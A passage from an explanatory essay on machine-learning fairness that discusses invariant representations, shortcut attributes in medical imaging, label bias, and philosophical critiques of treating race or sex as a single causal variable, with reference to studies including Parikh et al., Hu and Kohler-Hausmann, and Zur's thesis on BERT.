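| X-ray, edema | ordinary | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| X-ray, edema | marginal invariance | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
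| X-ray, edema | class-conditional invariance | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On Adult, the parity gap was narrower under marginal invariance, but the equalized-odds gap was wider and predictions were much less accurate. The equalized-odds gap widened on four of the five tabular datasets but narrowed on the fifth, COMPAS, and on both X-ray tasks, so the harm is not inevitable in practice. None of the methods achieved exact invariance.

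Class-conditional invariance did better on equalized odds in six of the seven tasks, with little loss of accuracy. But on Adult it widened the gap in calibration bias, the average difference between predicted and actual rates, from 0.02 to 0.15. It can also hide real differences between patients with the same diagnosis. If the disease is usually more severe in one group, the network has to give mild cases in that group the same representation as even milder cases in the other.

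All these error rates compare predictions with the recorded outcome, which can be wrong. *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2019) cites the case of arrest records, which exaggerate Black neighbourhoods' share of drug crime because police patrol those neighbourhoods more heavily. A predictor with parity would not match these records, but some of the predictions counted as errors could be correct.

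The experiments bear only indirectly on fixed-value interventions. Parikh and colleagues trained networks to remove all statistical traces of the attribute, including those in features relevant to the task. Holding one site constant leaves these features alone, so the predictor need not satisfy parity and the bound need not apply. The researchers also distinguish an invariant representation from an invariant model, whose output stays the same if only the attribute changes. Such a model is close to edit invariance, and its predictions can differ between groups when outcomes do. The results are more relevant to erasure, which can make a network treat similar people from different groups differently, as LEACE did in the world with unequal schools.

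### When the attribute is only a shortcut

The case for cutting off the attribute is strongest when the network uses it as a shortcut, a cue that happened to predict the outcome in the training data but has no bearing on the task. Suppose a hospital collected X-rays mostly from sick men and healthy women, even though the disease is equally common in both sexes. A network trained on these images may learn to add a point to every man's risk score. At another hospital, the network would then raise false alarms among men and miss disease in women. Holding the network's internal representation of sex constant removes the extra point and keeps the evidence in the image.

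If sex also has no effect on the image features that the network uses, the edited predictor satisfies counterfactual fairness and parity too, as it does when the schools are equally good. The same holds for a hiring network that learned from records in which biased managers gave one group higher ratings, provided that the groups' qualifications do not differ.

Parikh and colleagues accept that shortcuts are a danger. They found that all their ordinarily trained models encoded more about the attribute than accurate prediction required, and they recommend reducing this to the smallest amount that keeps predictions accurate, robust and fair. They advise against marginal invariance unless the outcome is about equally common in every group. For example, breast cancer affects few men, so a risk model that treated everyone as having the same sex would either overestimate the risk for many men or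 underestimate it for many women.

Data from other hospitals can help an engineer tell a shortcut from a useful cue, because a shortcut should stop working where the accidental correlation is absent.

### Is race or gender a single variable?

Causal definitions of fairness assume that one can change a person's sex or race in a model while everything else stays the same or responds in a known way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption is a conceptual error. They criticize modularity, the principle that intervening on one causal mechanism leaves the others intact.

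They first argue that attending Sunday Mass and believing in the Resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, so a causal diagram should not show them as effects of being Catholic. Two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom likewise constitute a water molecule rather than cause it, because they exist along with the molecule and a cause comes before its effect. If every Catholic began attending a Saturday service at a temple instead of Mass, a modular diagram would imply that the category "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects.

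The argument is about the category rather than each of its members. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that a particular Catholic can skip Mass or reject the Pope's authority, and that an experimenter can describe such a person to an employer. But describing such a person does not isolate the effect of being Catholic "on its own", because everyone involved still understands the category through the practices that define it.

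Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same about sex. In the usual diagram of the Berkeley case, sex affects the choice of department, and a researcher can separate this path from any direct effect on admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means socially, and part of the problem that anti-discrimination law exists to address. Chiappa and Gillam, by contrast, treat the path through department choice as fair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal diagrams with diagrams of the practices and beliefs that constitute a social group, as a basis for debating which treatment of its members is wrong.

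If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, path-specific fairness has no well-defined paths to block, and "had this person been of another race" has no clear meaning. Demographic parity and edit invariance can still serve as tests, since neither needs a causal model of the world. But it is less clear what a test of edit invariance shows, because Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also criticise the usual interpretation of audit studies, on which the résumé pairs are modelled. A name affects an employer through everything the employer associates with the group, so the experiment does not isolate the trait alone.

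Madras and colleagues had already defended treating sensitive attributes as causes against an older objection, the statistician Paul Holland's principle of "no causation without manipulation". This principle would rule out race as a cause because nobody can assign it in an experiment. Madras and colleagues side with Marini and Singer, who count internal attributes as well as external experiences among causes. They add two practical interpretations of the effect of race. VanderWeele and Robinson interpret it, under certain assumptions, as the effect of changing other variables related to race. Sen and Wasow treat race as a composite of parts, some of which an experimenter could in theory change.

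This defence answers Holland better than it answers Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. They doubt that the category would remain the same after the intervention, and their argument does not depend on the intervention being hard to carry out. Sen and Wasow's proposal comes closest to answering their objection, since it also treats race as made up of parts. Under that proposal, a researcher can test the effect of one part, such as a name or a neighbourhood, without claiming to have measured the effect of race as a whole.

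In reply, Zur acknowledges that a single variable may never capture a social category, and that the category and its surroundings influence each other, which a causal model without cycles cannot represent. The thesis therefore uses "gender" to mean only whatever affects the model's output on a particular set of test sentences. Modularity holds for this variable because an engineer can overwrite a site without changing the program's other equations.

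This reply supports a weaker conclusion. Holding this variable constant can show that BERT gives "he feels happy" and "she feels happy" the same score, but not that a hiring system is fair to women, whose gender has affected their education, work and how others describe them. Zur also warns that the reply may stop working once language models become part of online life, because the models would then help shape what gender means.
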